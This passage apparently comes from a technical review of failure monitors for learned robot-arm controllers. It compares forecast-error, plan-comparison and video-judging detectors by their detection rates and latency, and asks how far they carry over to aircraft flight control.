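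A forecasting monitor could use the same filter, since the filter needs only an alarm and some images. But the filter can only cancel alarms, so it cannot catch failures that the first detector missed, and it wrongly cancelled a few correct alarms. It is also slow, so frequent false alarms from the first stage would cause delays. Some errors, such as pressing the right buttons in the wrong order, are not visible in any single image.

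### Failures that the monitor predicts correctly

If a robot arm stops above a cup and the controller keeps commanding it to stay there, the forecast error will be close to zero because the next image will look like the last one. If the controller commands a movement and something blocks it, the error will be larger because the expected motion never appears. Huang and colleagues' monitor detected the anomaly in all ten runs in which they held the tissue in place.

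Learned controllers often fail in predictable ways. *FailureSpot* (2026) identifies three recurring patterns in failed runs, including a robot repeating an ineffective action, such as a grasp that keeps missing. The robot's successive action plans are then very similar, so a detector that checks for contradictions between them finds few. In Sentinel's tests, comparing plans detected 44% of failures of this general kind, in which the robot behaved consistently but made no progress. Adding a vision-language model that judged progress from video raised this to 93% and increased the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable when the arm is stalled.

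Failures other than stalls can also be predictable. In *GreenWAM*, Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) train one model that forecasts video and chooses actions together. If such a model chose a grasp that would miss and also forecast the miss, a forecast check would raise no alarm, because the outcome would match the forecast. A forecast warning could still work if something recognised the miss in the forecast.

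In Ward and colleagues' robot experiment, the monitor returned to normal after a failure. Uncertainty rose quickly as the robot tried to unplug a cable that was already in place, and then the robot dropped the cable. Once the cable was out of view, the empty grippers looked just as they do before a normal run, and uncertainty fell back to its usual level. An alarm that switches off when uncertainty falls would therefore have stopped while the cable was still on the floor.

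A longer horizon might help with stalls. A model trained directly to forecast how far the task will have advanced in 20 seconds would normally predict progress after a short pause, so its forecast error would rise if the robot stayed stalled. These studies do not test this idea. A simple time limit for each stage of the task would catch many of the same failures and should be the baseline for any such monitor.

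### From robot arms to aircraft

Speed is the most obvious obstacle to using these monitors in flight. Foresight takes 0.18 seconds to compute each score on a data-centre graphics processor, which is almost two steps of an aircraft controller that runs ten times a second. The flight-test monitor gave only 0.25 seconds of warning. Zhang and colleagues say that the delay may rule out tasks that need fast reactions.

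Most of that time is spent encoding images, however, which takes 0.12 seconds. Forecasting the next latent state takes 0.06 seconds, and the failure network takes less than a millisecond. An aircraft monitor that uses pitch, airspeed and a few other readings needs no image encoder and can use a far smaller world model. PEDM, for example, scores a transition in about 0.2 milliseconds.

The time available for a response is harder to change. Liu and colleagues note that mistakes in slow manipulation are relatively easy to correct, and an arm can usually stop and wait for help, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. A one-second detection delay may be acceptable when a needle slips but not when an aircraft is rolling over close to the ground. The false alarm limits also do not transfer to an hour of flight, because they apply to runs of a single short task.

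The kinds of failure differ too. Dropped cables and misplaced rings have no close equivalent in flight. The closest tests are those where the surgical robot moved the wrong distance for a given command and where the simulated block had altered friction, since both change the dynamics. Knowing the commands helped a lot in the surgical robot test, and should help in flight for the same reason.

Huang and colleagues' scoring method also looks worth trying on flight data, because it adjusts for moments that are hard to predict, such as turbulence. It would need testing there, including on flights where two different manoeuvres are both normal. For now, Domberg and Schildbach's work on a quadcopter, in which the world model forecast flight readings instead of images, is more relevant to flight control than any of the robot-arm experiments.
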